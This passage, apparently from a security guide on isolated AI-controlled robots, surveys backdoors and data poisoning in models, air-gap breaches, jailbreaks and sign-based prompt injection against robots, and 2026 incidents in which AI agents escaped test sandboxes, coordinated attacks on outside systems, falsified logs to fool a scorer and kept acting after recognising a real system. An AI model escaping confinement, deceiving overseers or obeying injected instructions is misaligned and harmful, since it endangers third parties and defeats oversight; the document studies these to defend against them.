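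Uptane's design has also had flaws. In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) used software to search a mathematical model of version 2.1 for sequences of events that would violate its security guarantees. They found six new weaknesses and rediscovered five known ones. The new weaknesses let an attacker block updates or make a vehicle install the wrong ones. Uptane's standards body confirmed all six and suggested changes to the specification. The analysis concentrated on the small computers that perform the weaker check, which is one more reason to avoid that check in a robot's safety controllers.

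Even a flawless version of Uptane would deliver a bad update that the maker had approved. Samuel and colleagues explicitly assume that the maker manages its software securely. If an employee adds something malicious, or the model learned from poisoned data, every signature will still be valid.

### Code, weights, maps and instructions

The checks that remain depend on what the file contains, so the station should separate an update into its parts.

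| Import | Simplest form | What the station can check | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Source code that the site can compile itself, if the maker provides it | Known malicious software, permissions, behaviour in tests | Harmful actions that the tests didn't set off |
| Model weights | A file that holds only numbers | Size, layout, behaviour in tests | Backdoors and learned faults |
| Maps | A grid of open, blocked and forbidden squares | Every square, against the building plan | Errors in the plan itself |
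| Task instructions | A choice from a fixed list | Every field, against a list of allowed values | A permitted task at a bad time |

Maps allow the most thorough check. A 100 by 50 metre floor, divided into 5-centimetre squares, has 2 million squares. A short program can confirm that every square has one of three values and that no open square lies on a staircase. It can then show a person only the squares that have changed since the last map.

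Instructions are nearly as easy to check if the site uses a fixed list. For example, "take item 14 to room 6" has two numbers to check. Free text is much harder, because a VLA may respond to any sentence and nobody can list in advance all the sentences that would cause trouble. A site that needs free text could let staff type it on the day but refuse to import it in files.

Some common formats for model weights let a file run commands as soon as a program opens it, so the station should copy the weights into a format that doesn't. It can also check the file's size. The hospital's model should take up 14 GB plus a short description, so an extra gigabyte needs an explanation. But these checks only show that the file is a set of numbers with the right layout. The station can't find out how those numbers will make the robot behave without running the model.

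### What the charging-station rule stops

The wired-station rule that Vermeer and colleagues propose stops a stranger in the car park from installing software over Bluetooth, but it also brings every robot to a known place at regular times. Suppose 10,000 robots charge daily at 200 stations, 50 to each. An intruder who controls one station can reach 50 robots within a day. If all the stations take their files from one server, an intruder who breaks into that server can reach all 10,000. A compromised robot could also infect the station it docks at, which could then infect the other 49.

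Designers can make the station a less useful target. The robot should check every signature itself, and the station should hold no signing keys, so that an intruder there can't create an update the robot will accept. Charging and updating should use separate docks. The hospital has already disconnected the data contacts on its charger, so a robot that charges every day might use the update dock only once a month. The update dock can stay locked and switched off the rest of the time, and staff can restore its software from a clean copy before each session.

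With these additions, the wired-station rule is a good defence against outsiders. Without them, it replaces many small targets with a few large ones.

### Why no scanner can catch everything

Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly identify every virus. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, spreads if the checker classifies it as safe, and does nothing if the checker classifies it as a virus. Either result would be wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of malicious behaviour.

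Cohen's proof still allows for useful checkers. A checker can catch most malicious programs, or all of them if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones too. It can also be perfect on simpler data. The map check always gives the right answer about its three permitted values, because a grid of squares can't run anything. The strongest argument for converting files to simple formats is that Cohen's proof doesn't apply to them.

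A model's weights fall between a map and a program. Testers can try only a sample of the images a VLA might receive. If the VLA takes one image at a time, testing it on every possible image would in principle show everything it does, but even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 bytes, and the number of different images that size has more than 362,000 digits.

That allows a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide one from any efficient test. In one construction, the model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid digital signature, which is hidden in tiny changes to the data. A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. If forging signatures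 is as hard as cryptographers believe, no realistic amount of testing will reveal the backdoor.

Someone who studies the model's internal structure might still be able to detect this construction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for certain simple kinds of network, where even someone with all the weights and training data can't efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one. That result depends on another cryptographic assumption and covers far simpler models than a VLA. Nobody has shown that an attacker has used either method on a robot, but the proofs do mean that passing many tests doesn't show a model is free of backdoors.

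### Backdoors that researchers have planted

Researchers have planted cruder backdoors in VLAs, and these also survive ordinary testing. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026) describes BadVLA, an attack presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference. The altered model performed its tasks almost normally until a trigger appeared, then moved off the correct path. The backdoor still worked after researchers moved the model to other tasks and trained it further. A hospital that trains an imported model to work in its own storeroom therefore can't assume that the extra training will remove a backdoor.

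The same article reports that GoBA, another 2025 attack, used ordinary objects such as a coffee mug as triggers. The attack succeeded 97% of the time when the trigger was present and did not reduce performance when it was absent. VicOne sponsored the article and sells a product that tests robots in simulation, so it benefits if readers worry about such attacks. Still, the reported results show a problem for a test cage. If the trigger is a particular mug and the cage has no such mug, even 10,000 successful trials would not reveal the attack. Testers should bring in objects from the place where the robot will work, including ones unrelated to its tasks.

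An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor through a model's training data, without access to the maker's computers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to meaningless text. About 250 such documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models.

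The experiment used text and a harmless behaviour, so its figure of 250 shouldn't be assumed to apply to robots. But if a similar number held for video, a fleet's exported recordings would be a realistic route for an attack. The hospital's robot exports 20 clips of failed tasks a day, so it would produce 250 in 13 days. The maker can't rely on data from honest sites to outweigh data from one dishonest site. It should limit how much any single site contributes to a training run and use the labels on each batch to check where the data came from.

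Reviewing the data may not be enough either. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to remove anything suspicious and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different original models.

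This matters to robot makers because they often use a large model to label or generate the data for a smaller one. If both come from the same original model, a fault could pass between them through data that looks clean. Using unrelated models may not prevent this, because Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a modified version of the attack works across different models. It also worked after another model had reworded every example. Converting data to a simpler format, which protects well against malicious documents, may therefore do little against this attack.

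Some defences check the model instead of the data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner for language models, which tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner extracts these examples and uses them to reconstruct the trigger. A site with access to the weights could try such a tool on the language part of a VLA. It would probably be less helpful against a visual trigger such as a mug, which the model can't repeat as a phrase.

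The station can't yet certify a model's weights the way it can certify a map, so the site has to assume that some bad models will pass and use the remaining steps to limit what they can do.

### Simulation, the cage and the first few robots

In simulation, the station can run thousands of tasks overnight and compare the old and new models on identical scenes. It should also replay the recordings that the hospital never exported. If the new model commands an arm to move much faster than the old one did in the same scene, a person should find out why before the model runs on a real robot.

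Trials in the cage show problems that a simulator leaves out, such as slipping feet and worn joints. Testers can also set the robot's clock forward by a year to look for behaviour that begins on a certain date. They should measure radio signals and network traffic during the trial, since an update may switch on something that the channel inventory lists as off.

A single robot gathers experience slowly. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears at random about once in 1,000 hours of work. The table assumes eight hours of work a day.

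| Trial | Robot-hours | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One caged robot for a week | 56 | 5% |
| 50 working robots for two weeks | 5,600 | 99.6% |

Most of the protection against rare accidental faults therefore comes from the gradual release rather than the cage. Uptane also recommends trying updates on reserved vehicles before releasing them to the rest of the fleet. The first 50 robots shouldn't all do the easiest job in the quietest building, or the trial will miss faults that appear elsewhere. They also need close supervision, because the people near them are taking part in a test.

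### When 95% is not enough

Suppose a maker sends out 26 updates a year, 1 in 1,000 of them is malicious, and the checks catch 95% of malicious ones. The expected number that gets through is:

26 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0013 a year

That is about one bad release every 770 years. If each release goes to 10,000 robots, an average of 13 robots a year receive a bad one, but the actual number is zero in almost every year and 10,000 in the year a bad release gets through. A hospital can plan for 13 faulty robots with spare machines and a repair contract, but it needs quite different plans for a day when all its robots, and those of every other customer, turn hostile together.

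The average is also for only one maker. If 200 makers had the same figures, together they would have 0.26 bad releases a year, or about one every four years.

A larger problem is that the 95% comes from tests on known examples, and an attacker who can get a copy of the checks can rehearse. Suppose each new attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing. After 14 attempts, the attacker has a 51% chance of having found at least one that passes, and after 60 attempts, a 95% chance. The attacker then submits only that one. Against such a person the checks catch almost nothing, and the estimate becomes:

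26 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.026 a year, or one every 38 years

Even this is too optimistic, because the figure of 1 in 1,000 is based on the assumption that attacks happen at random. Someone who has prepared a malicious update and has a way to get it signed will use it when it does the most damage, so the chance for that year is close to 1.

The site can make it harder for an attacker to rehearse by choosing test scenes at random from recordings that never leave the building and by changing the objects in the cage. When a file fails, the site should tell the supplier that there is a problem but not share the full test results. Most usefully, it can treat a failed security check as an incident and accept nothing more from that supplier until someone has explained the failure. An attacker who can't rehearse elsewhere then gets one attempt, with a 5% chance of success, instead of 60 attempts.

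A second set of checks by a different team also helps. If each set catches 95% of bad updates and their misses are independent, only 1 bad update in 400 passes both. The benefit is usually smaller because both teams can overlook the same trigger. For example, if neither team tests the robot with a mug in the cage, the second set of checks won't help catch an update that causes bad behaviour only when a mug is present.

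Gradual release limits the damage even when every check has failed, provided the harm appears early. If the maker updates 50 robots and waits two weeks, a malicious update that acts within that time reaches 50 robots instead of 10,000. An attacker who knows the schedule can delay the harm until the wait is over, so gradual release protects best against accidents and impatient attackers. Running different versions at different sites helps against a patient attacker, because a trigger then can't affect all the robots at once.

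The delay from staged trials limits how cautious a site can be. With one week in the cage, two weeks on 50 robots and two on 1,000, the last robots wait five weeks for an update. If a new update came out every two weeks, the site would have up to three versions under trial at once. Most isolated sites will prefer to skip some updates and import perhaps four times a year. They then have fewer imports to check, but the danger doesn't fall in proportion. Each version usually builds on the one before, so a backdoor in a release the hospital skipped may still be in the one it installs.

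## How isolation fails even when the network is closed

Even if the hospital removes the radios from its storeroom robot and checks every import, the robot still has contact with the outside world through the discs technicians bring, what its cameras see and where it can walk. A failure through any of these may not set off a network alarm, so an operator has to know what other signs to look for, which depend on the cause.

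### Carried media and suppliers

The best-known breach of an isolated site was carried out by Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control computers had no internet connection. The worm got in on removable drives, probably through outside contractors whose own computers it had infected first. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the control room's screens kept showing normal readings. By some estimates it broke about 1,000 centrifuges. Parts of Stuxnet carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies, so a signature check alone would have let those parts through.

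The false readings are the most worrying part for robot operators. A robot's status screen gets its data from the same computer that an intruder would control, so it may look normal throughout an attack. The operator needs at least one measurement from equipment the robot can't alter, such as a power meter on the charging dock or a fixed camera in the corridor. If the robot reports little activity during a shift but takes 50% more charge than usual, someone should find out what it was doing.

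A more recent case involved theft instead of sabotage. In 2024 the security company ESET reported that a group it calls GoldenJackal had taken documents from isolated computers at a European government organisation, in an operation that ran from May 2022 to March 2024. The group got in through a USB drive that staff used on both connected and isolated machines. The drive carried the group's software in and the stolen files out, so the attack worked without connecting the isolated computers to a network.

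The hospital could stop the outward half of such an operation by never letting an import disc leave again. Staff would shred each import disc after use and send exports out through the diode or on a new disc from the checking station. If a drive has to come back out, the station has to compare the whole drive with a copy made before it went in, to find any data that staff didn't put there. An ordinary list of files may miss such data, because some espionage software hides its files from the operating system.

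The controls on discs need to cover contractors too. A visiting technician should use the hospital's own maintenance laptop, even if the supplier's has better tools.

### Isolation that staff only believed in

In 2026, AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) reached real systems from tests that their developers thought were isolated. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are walled-off virtual computers in a data centre, and software settings were supposed to keep them off the internet. None of the cases involved a robot or crossed an air gap, so they are poor evidence against physically removing a radio. They are much better evidence about site-only networks and filtered access, which also depend on being set up correctly.

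The largest case began with tests of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had disabled internet access and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. But the sandboxes shared an internal service with a limited internet connection, and flaws in that service let the agents exchange messages and reach outside systems. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

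Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They looked mainly at a single week in July, so the account of earlier events is OpenAI's own.

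By that account, an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time, but the people who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not grasp its significance. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. The alert that led to a full response came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on.

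Robots in an isolated fleet also share services, such as an update dock or a server in the building. If 50 robots can all write to the dock's storage, a file that one leaves there could influence another. Nobody has reported this with robots, but giving each robot its own storage area would easily prevent it. Staff should also treat an unexplained crash of the dock as a possible breach. Reinstalling the dock's software gets the robots working again but can destroy the evidence of why the dock failed.

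Logs from inside the barrier may not be reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where an agent had run a different command from the one recorded. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not their supervisors, but a false log also misleads supervisors, which is another reason to have a fixed camera or a separate recorder.

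OpenAI has since added controls intended to keep one compromised service from opening a route to the internet. It also requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It had similar monitoring at the time but did not use it on these tests.

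#### An open connection that nobody had checked

Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found a simpler failure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

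The earliest incident dated from April, so it went undetected for about three months. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

They were also rare. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into an outside organisation's systems. Staff reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Occasional spot checks of a robot's logs are also likely to miss a rare failure. Testing the connection itself would have been far easier, and Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet path beforehand, along with live monitoring, among the measures that would have helped.

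A robot site can test its isolation with a laptop and a server it owns on the internet. Staff plug the laptop in where the robot would go and try to contact the server by every method they can think of. If the server records a contact, the isolation has failed. A weekly test would have limited a mistake like Anthropic's to about seven days instead of three months, if it covered the open path.

The false instructions probably made matters worse. Because the models had been told that everything was simulated, they mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. One model realized it had reached a real system and continued. Another correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it wasn't. A third stopped once it had good evidence that the system was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents without a controlled comparison don't establish that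 newer models behave better.

For robots, this suggests that trials in a cage should use true instructions. A robot told that it is in a simulation might treat a real technician as part of the scene. This is an inference from software agents, but false instructions offer too little benefit to justify the risk. Telling a robot "you have no network access" doesn't disconnect it, so the sentence should not count as a safeguard.

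Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). By 31 August, it still attributed the models' internet access to the misconfiguration, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But it now saw faults in the models too, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. When a model unexpectedly gains internet access, a new detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a later assessment, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Those audits now include a deliberately misconfigured task.

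#### An alarm that didn't stop anything

OpenAI's next failure came on 20 September, after it had tightened its security. A model in training was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web, but a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, let it send questions to an outside chatbot, even though the training already penalised this behaviour. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed" the model could not reach the live internet.

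This time monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic stop did not work. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped by itself, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In that time the model asked a chatbot some questions, which did little harm, but a robot walking at one metre a second could have travelled nine kilometres.

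OpenAI responded with two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, and a short list of permitted addresses. It also set teams of agents to attack its own sandboxes. The agents still found ways out through unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had set up wrongly, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

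OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood had found more, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the patches.

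OpenAI has far more security staff than a hospital, and it was looking for this kind of failure. A hospital that relies on network settings should expect similar gaps and fewer people to find them, which is another reason to remove radios instead of switching them off.

### Instructions through the cameras and microphones

A robot that follows ordinary language can receive an instruction from anything it sees or hears. Its model may not reliably distinguish words its owner typed from words written on a wall. A data diode can't block these instructions, because they enter through the robot's own cameras and microphones.

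Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested the idea in *CHAI* (2025) by showing signs with misleading text to AI-controlled vehicles and drones. The text succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving system and 68.1% against a drone choosing where to land. On a small real vehicle, the success rate was above 87%. They used a program to search for the most effective wording, so an ordinary poster would presumably mislead a robot much less often. But anyone with a copy of the same model could run that search elsewhere and bring in a printed sign.

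Spoken or typed requests can also get past a robot's refusals. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which robots refused a direct order to hit someone. When the researchers presented harmful requests as dialogue for a film, the robots stopped refusing, and a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device. Barez gives no success rates, but an earlier study by some of the same research group does. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to keep rewording harmful requests until the robot's model accepted them. This method often succeeded in every trial on the systems tested, which were a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a Unitree Go2.

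Those were older models, but the problem hasn't gone away, since GPT-6 Astra needed no film script to attack the baby doll.

The instruction may not even be audible. In 2017 researchers at Zhejiang University showed that phones and smart speakers would carry out commands sent as ultrasound, which people can't hear. Nobody seems to have tested this on a humanoid robot, though many have the same sort of microphone.

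#### Which defences still work

Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), which summarises a *Science Robotics* paper by Robey, Barez and others, recommends giving the model explicit rules, putting safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and including examples of safe and unsafe actions in the model's training data. The rules look weakest against a sign, because the model reads both as text and has to choose which to follow. Checks at other stages are more promising if they don't rely on that model's interpretation of the scene.

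Such a check could be quite simple for the hospital. Staff choose a job from a fixed menu, and a small separate program, which has no access to the camera images, compares each proposed action with that job. If the job is to unpack boxes in the storeroom and the robot proposes to open the outer door, the program blocks the action. Staff should treat the blocked action as a warning and check what was in front of the robot at the time, since whatever caused the proposal may still be on the wall.

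The menu also prevents the film-script trick, because nobody can type free text into it. With the microphones disconnected, nobody can speak to the robot either. A site that needs speech could fit a switch that connects the microphone only while somebody holds it down. Any command logged while nobody was holding the switch would then need to be explained.

None of these measures stops someone from moving a label. If a visitor swaps the labels on two shelves of medicine, the robot carries out a permitted job in the permitted room with the wrong box. There is no suspicious text to detect, and the checking program approves every step. Barez makes a related point about a kettle, where the same movement can fill a mug or scald a child's hand, depending on which is underneath. The hospital would need a check after delivery, such as a nurse who scans the package before using it.

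Barez proposes making safety independent of the AI, with a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms can't enter. These measures would limit injuries whatever the source of the instruction, but they wouldn't detect the swapped labels.

### A robot can leave the place that was checked

A security team can inspect the room around a fixed computer once and then lock the door. A mobile robot changes its surroundings all day. Suppose an outsider's device has to be within 10 metres to exchange data with a machine by radio. For a fixed computer, that covers a circle of about 314 square metres. For a robot that patrols a straight 200-metre corridor, it covers:

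200 × 20 + 314 = 4,314 square metres

This is nearly 14 times the area, not counting the floors above and below. An inspector would have to check all of it and repeat the check whenever someone installs a new printer.

The robot also has a body that can act on what it finds. The evidence for the resulting dangers is uneven, and some have only been inferred from what robots or language models can do separately.

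| What might happen | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A compromised robot infects another within radio range | Demonstrated, with two Unitree G1s in one room |
| A robot comes across a sign that changes what it does | Demonstrated in tests, on a small vehicle |
| A robot goes somewhere its operator didn't intend | Demonstrated, by the Go2 that walked into a bin |
| A robot carries someone's phone or hidden transmitter into a restricted room | Inferred. It needs a person to put the device there, but no fault in the robot |
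| A robot plugs itself into a wall socket or operates another machine | Inferred. Current models are still poor at fine hand movements |
| A robot asks a passer-by to connect it | Inferred from the ability of language models to persuade people |

The transmitter deserves more attention than the wall socket. A visitor could drop a phone into a delivery robot's tray today. If the robot then parks beside isolated equipment, the visitor has a camera and a radio in a room they could not have entered. Isolated machines can also leak data slowly through sound, light, heat or other physical emissions if a receiver is close enough.

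The boundary therefore has to be a controlled area around the robot, not just a setting on it. A fault or an intruder could make the robot ignore an imported hospital map that marks the lobby as forbidden, but a locked door still works if the robot's software fails. Because the hospital wants a humanoid that opens doors, the door needs a lock that the robot's hands can't operate. A staff badge reader would work because the robot's own tag reader is disconnected, but it won't help if people hold the door open for the robot.

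The hospital also cannot rely on someone running after the robot. According to Barez, a humanoid finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, or about seven metres a second. It ran on a mapped track in its own lane, and few working robots are nearly that fast, but a robot at that speed would cover a 50-metre corridor in about seven seconds.

Inside the controlled area, the hospital should disconnect unused wall sockets and keep out equipment with radios. Staff and visitors should leave their phones in lockers at the door. This also makes a simple radio detector, which is nearly useless in a corridor full of phones, very informative, because any nearby signal then means that somebody has forgotten the rule or that the robot has brought something in. The robot also needs a quick inspection each time it enters, including its tray and underside.

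The rule suits one storeroom, and perhaps a service corridor at night, but it can't work across a whole hospital. If the robot has to make deliveries on the wards, the hospital should stop describing the robot's surroundings as controlled and assume that strangers will get close to it.

### Staff who work around the barrier

Every safeguard described so far takes up somebody's time, often that of people who didn't ask for it. Nurses who have to lock up their phones ten times a day, for example, will sometimes keep them in a pocket instead.

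In 2008 malicious software called Agent.BTZ spread through US military networks, including classified ones, after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The military banned flash drives that November. In early 2010 it allowed them again with restrictions, because some units had no other practical way to move data.

A small temptation adds up across a team. Suppose 20 people work with the robots, and each has a 1% chance in any week of taking a shortcut, such as plugging in an unchecked drive or connecting the maintenance laptop to a phone:

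20 × 0.01 × 52 = about 10 shortcuts a year

All 20 may be conscientious. In this invented example, each of them slips only once in two years on average, yet the hospital has an unrecorded breach almost every month. Training that halved the rate would still leave about five a year.

A supervisor can look for traces of workarounds, such as a robot with a newer map than the import log shows or a seal whose number differs from the one on file. A lack of import requests can also be a sign. If a storeroom has had new shelving for a month and nobody has asked to import a new map, staff have either stopped using the robot there or found their own way to update it.

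Discipline alone is likely to teach people to hide their shortcuts. Making the approved route quick would help more, where a quick check is good enough. A program can compare a new map with the building plan in minutes, so a map shouldn't wait five weeks behind a set of model weights. If maps and weights had separate queues, a technician could have the new shelving on the robot's map by the afternoon and would have little reason to use a USB drive.

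Repairs are harder to speed up. In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, the team without Claude struggled to connect to the robot even with internet access, which a technician at an isolated site may not have. When a robot breaks down late in a shift, the obvious shortcut is to put the maintenance laptop online and ask a general model for help. If the laptop is also plugged into the robot, the model has all the access that Opus 4.7 needed to control a robot.

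The site should therefore keep the manuals and a repair assistant on a computer with no internet connection, and give technicians a phone number that someone answers at night. If they still need outside help, they can describe the fault by phone and type in the answer themselves. This is slow, and someone could still talk them into a bad command, but it doesn't connect the robot to anything.

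## Stopping, supervising and patching a robot that is offline

Once the hospital has removed the connection that the robot's supplier would use to repair it, there are few options besides repair by phone, which is slow. That connection would also let the owner stop, watch and patch the robot remotely, but it could let an attacker in. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson describe this conflict in the 2026 post that launched Convergent Robotics, a research lab for the safety of AI that acts in the physical world. Without a connection, shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how quickly anyone can respond. Permanent connections avoid the visits but create security and privacy risks.

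Having to visit each robot in person slows down owners as much as it does intruders. Reaching 1,000 isolated robots would take an intruder 500 hours, and twenty technicians working eight-hour days would need just over three days to do the same, not counting travel.

Vermeer and colleagues ask for both a ban on general wireless reception and a secure wireless channel for authorised humans. That channel would let people steer the robot as well as stop it, so anyone who stole the channel's key could steer the robot too. An owner can avoid much of this danger by handling stopping, supervision and patching separately. Stopping the robot takes only a very short signal, supervising it only requires data sent from the robot, and a patch can usually wait until the robot is docked.

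### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Most industrial arms are bolted to the floor, so cutting the power is usually a safe way to stop one. In machine safety standards, this is a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power, and a category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop takes away a walking humanoid's ability to catch itself or lower itself gently. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Its author, Nathan Bivans, is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety equipment, but the physics is easy to check. His example is a robot that weighs 150 pounds (68 kilograms). If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres as it falls, the energy released is:

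68 × 9.8 × 0.8 = about 530 joules

A 10-kilogram box dropped from more than five metres would land with the same energy.

A legged robot needs a safe state, a condition in which it can stop without causing harm. A wheeled cart can brake where it is, but a humanoid has to sit or kneel, which takes time and clear floor space. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a malfunctioning robot should give priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding critical infrastructure, and then to moving to an area where it can wait for repair.

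Sitting down depends on the balance software, which may have failed or be under an intruder's control. Agility Robotics changed the design of its humanoid robot, Digit, several times because of problems like this. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that by the third generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with that controller. Agility later put a dedicated safety computer on board, which can step in when the main control system makes a mistake. Digit now makes a category 1 stop if it loses communication, and the customer's staff can intervene on site with a control pendant.

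Agility doesn't say how often these stops fail, and it still keeps deployed robots behind barriers. But its experience supports Ando's proposal that the robot's own controllers should have the final authority to stop it.

The hospital could set the safety computer to give the main computer three seconds to seat the robot, then cut the power even if the robot is still standing. A hijacked robot might stay standing and fall when the power is cut. People should therefore stay further away than the robot is tall, and further still if it is moving or has its arms out.

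No finished international standard covers this kind of stop. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which means they balance under active control and could become unstable without power. The definition reflects the danger of cutting the power, but the public summary doesn't prescribe a way to stop. The text is a committee draft, so its requirements may change. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which suggests publication around mid-2028. Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write the standard, says the standard should define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them.

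The draft applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. The hospital's locked storeroom might qualify, but a ward probably wouldn't.

### Stopping the robot without a network

The hospital has at least four ways to stop or restrain its robot without the internet. The expiring permission in the table is based on the dead man's handle on a train, which the driver has to keep holding, and on the short-lived timestamp in The Update Framework. It doesn't seem to come from any published robot design.

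| Method | Time to take effect | What an intruder who controls it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button on the body | Seconds, once someone reaches it | Stop the robot | Someone has to approach a dangerous machine |
| Stop radio that carries no other data | Under a second, plus the time to sit | Stop the robot or prevent a stop | Interference and limited range |
| Permission that expires unless renewed at the dock | Hours | Withhold or extend permission to work | Too slow for an emergency |
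| Independent checker on board | Before the action starts | Approve dangerous actions | Errors of judgement |

The stop button is the simplest way to stop the robot and the hardest to abuse from a distance. But Alt and colleagues worry that an advanced AI with access to its own hardware could remove its guardrails, and this makes any safety device on the robot harder to protect. A humanoid might cover its button or pull out a wire. Nobody seems to have shown a robot doing this deliberately, and current models are clumsy, but the hospital can cheaply prepare for it. If the motors run only while current flows through the button's circuit, pulling out the wire also stops the robot.

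#### A radio that stops the robot by going silent

A stop radio is safer if it continuously sends a signal to carry on, provided the robot can sit down when the signal is lost. Jamming the frequency then stops the robot, whereas jamming a radio that only sends a stop signal would keep the robot running. Bivans recommends a constant "heartbeat" of this kind, but he also wants the robot to exchange information with a site-wide controller that sets where it may go. An isolated site could use the heartbeat without that exchange.

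Suppose the transmitter sends ten coded signals a second and the robot stops after missing three in a row. A robot walking at one metre a second travels about 30 centimetres before it begins to stop. If each signal has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, the expected number of false stops in an eight-hour shift is:

288,000 × 0.01³ = about 0.29

False stops happen roughly once every three or four shifts, which might tempt staff to switch the system off. Waiting for five missed signals adds 20 centimetres to the stopping distance but reduces false stops to about one in 35,000 shifts. Real signal losses come in bursts, for example behind a metal door, so the hospital has to measure them along the robot's route.

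Each signal needs a cryptographic code and a counter, or an intruder could record old signals and replay them to keep the robot moving. The receiver should have no transmitter and should connect to the safety computer only by a single wire that carries either "continue" or "stop". That way, even an intruder who has the key can't use this radio to steer the robot or load software. The hospital would have to add the receiver to its channel inventory and test it like any other radio.

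A low-powered transmitter also helps keep the robot in its controlled area. If the signal reaches only the storeroom, a robot that walks out will lose it and soon sit down, even if its map is wrong.

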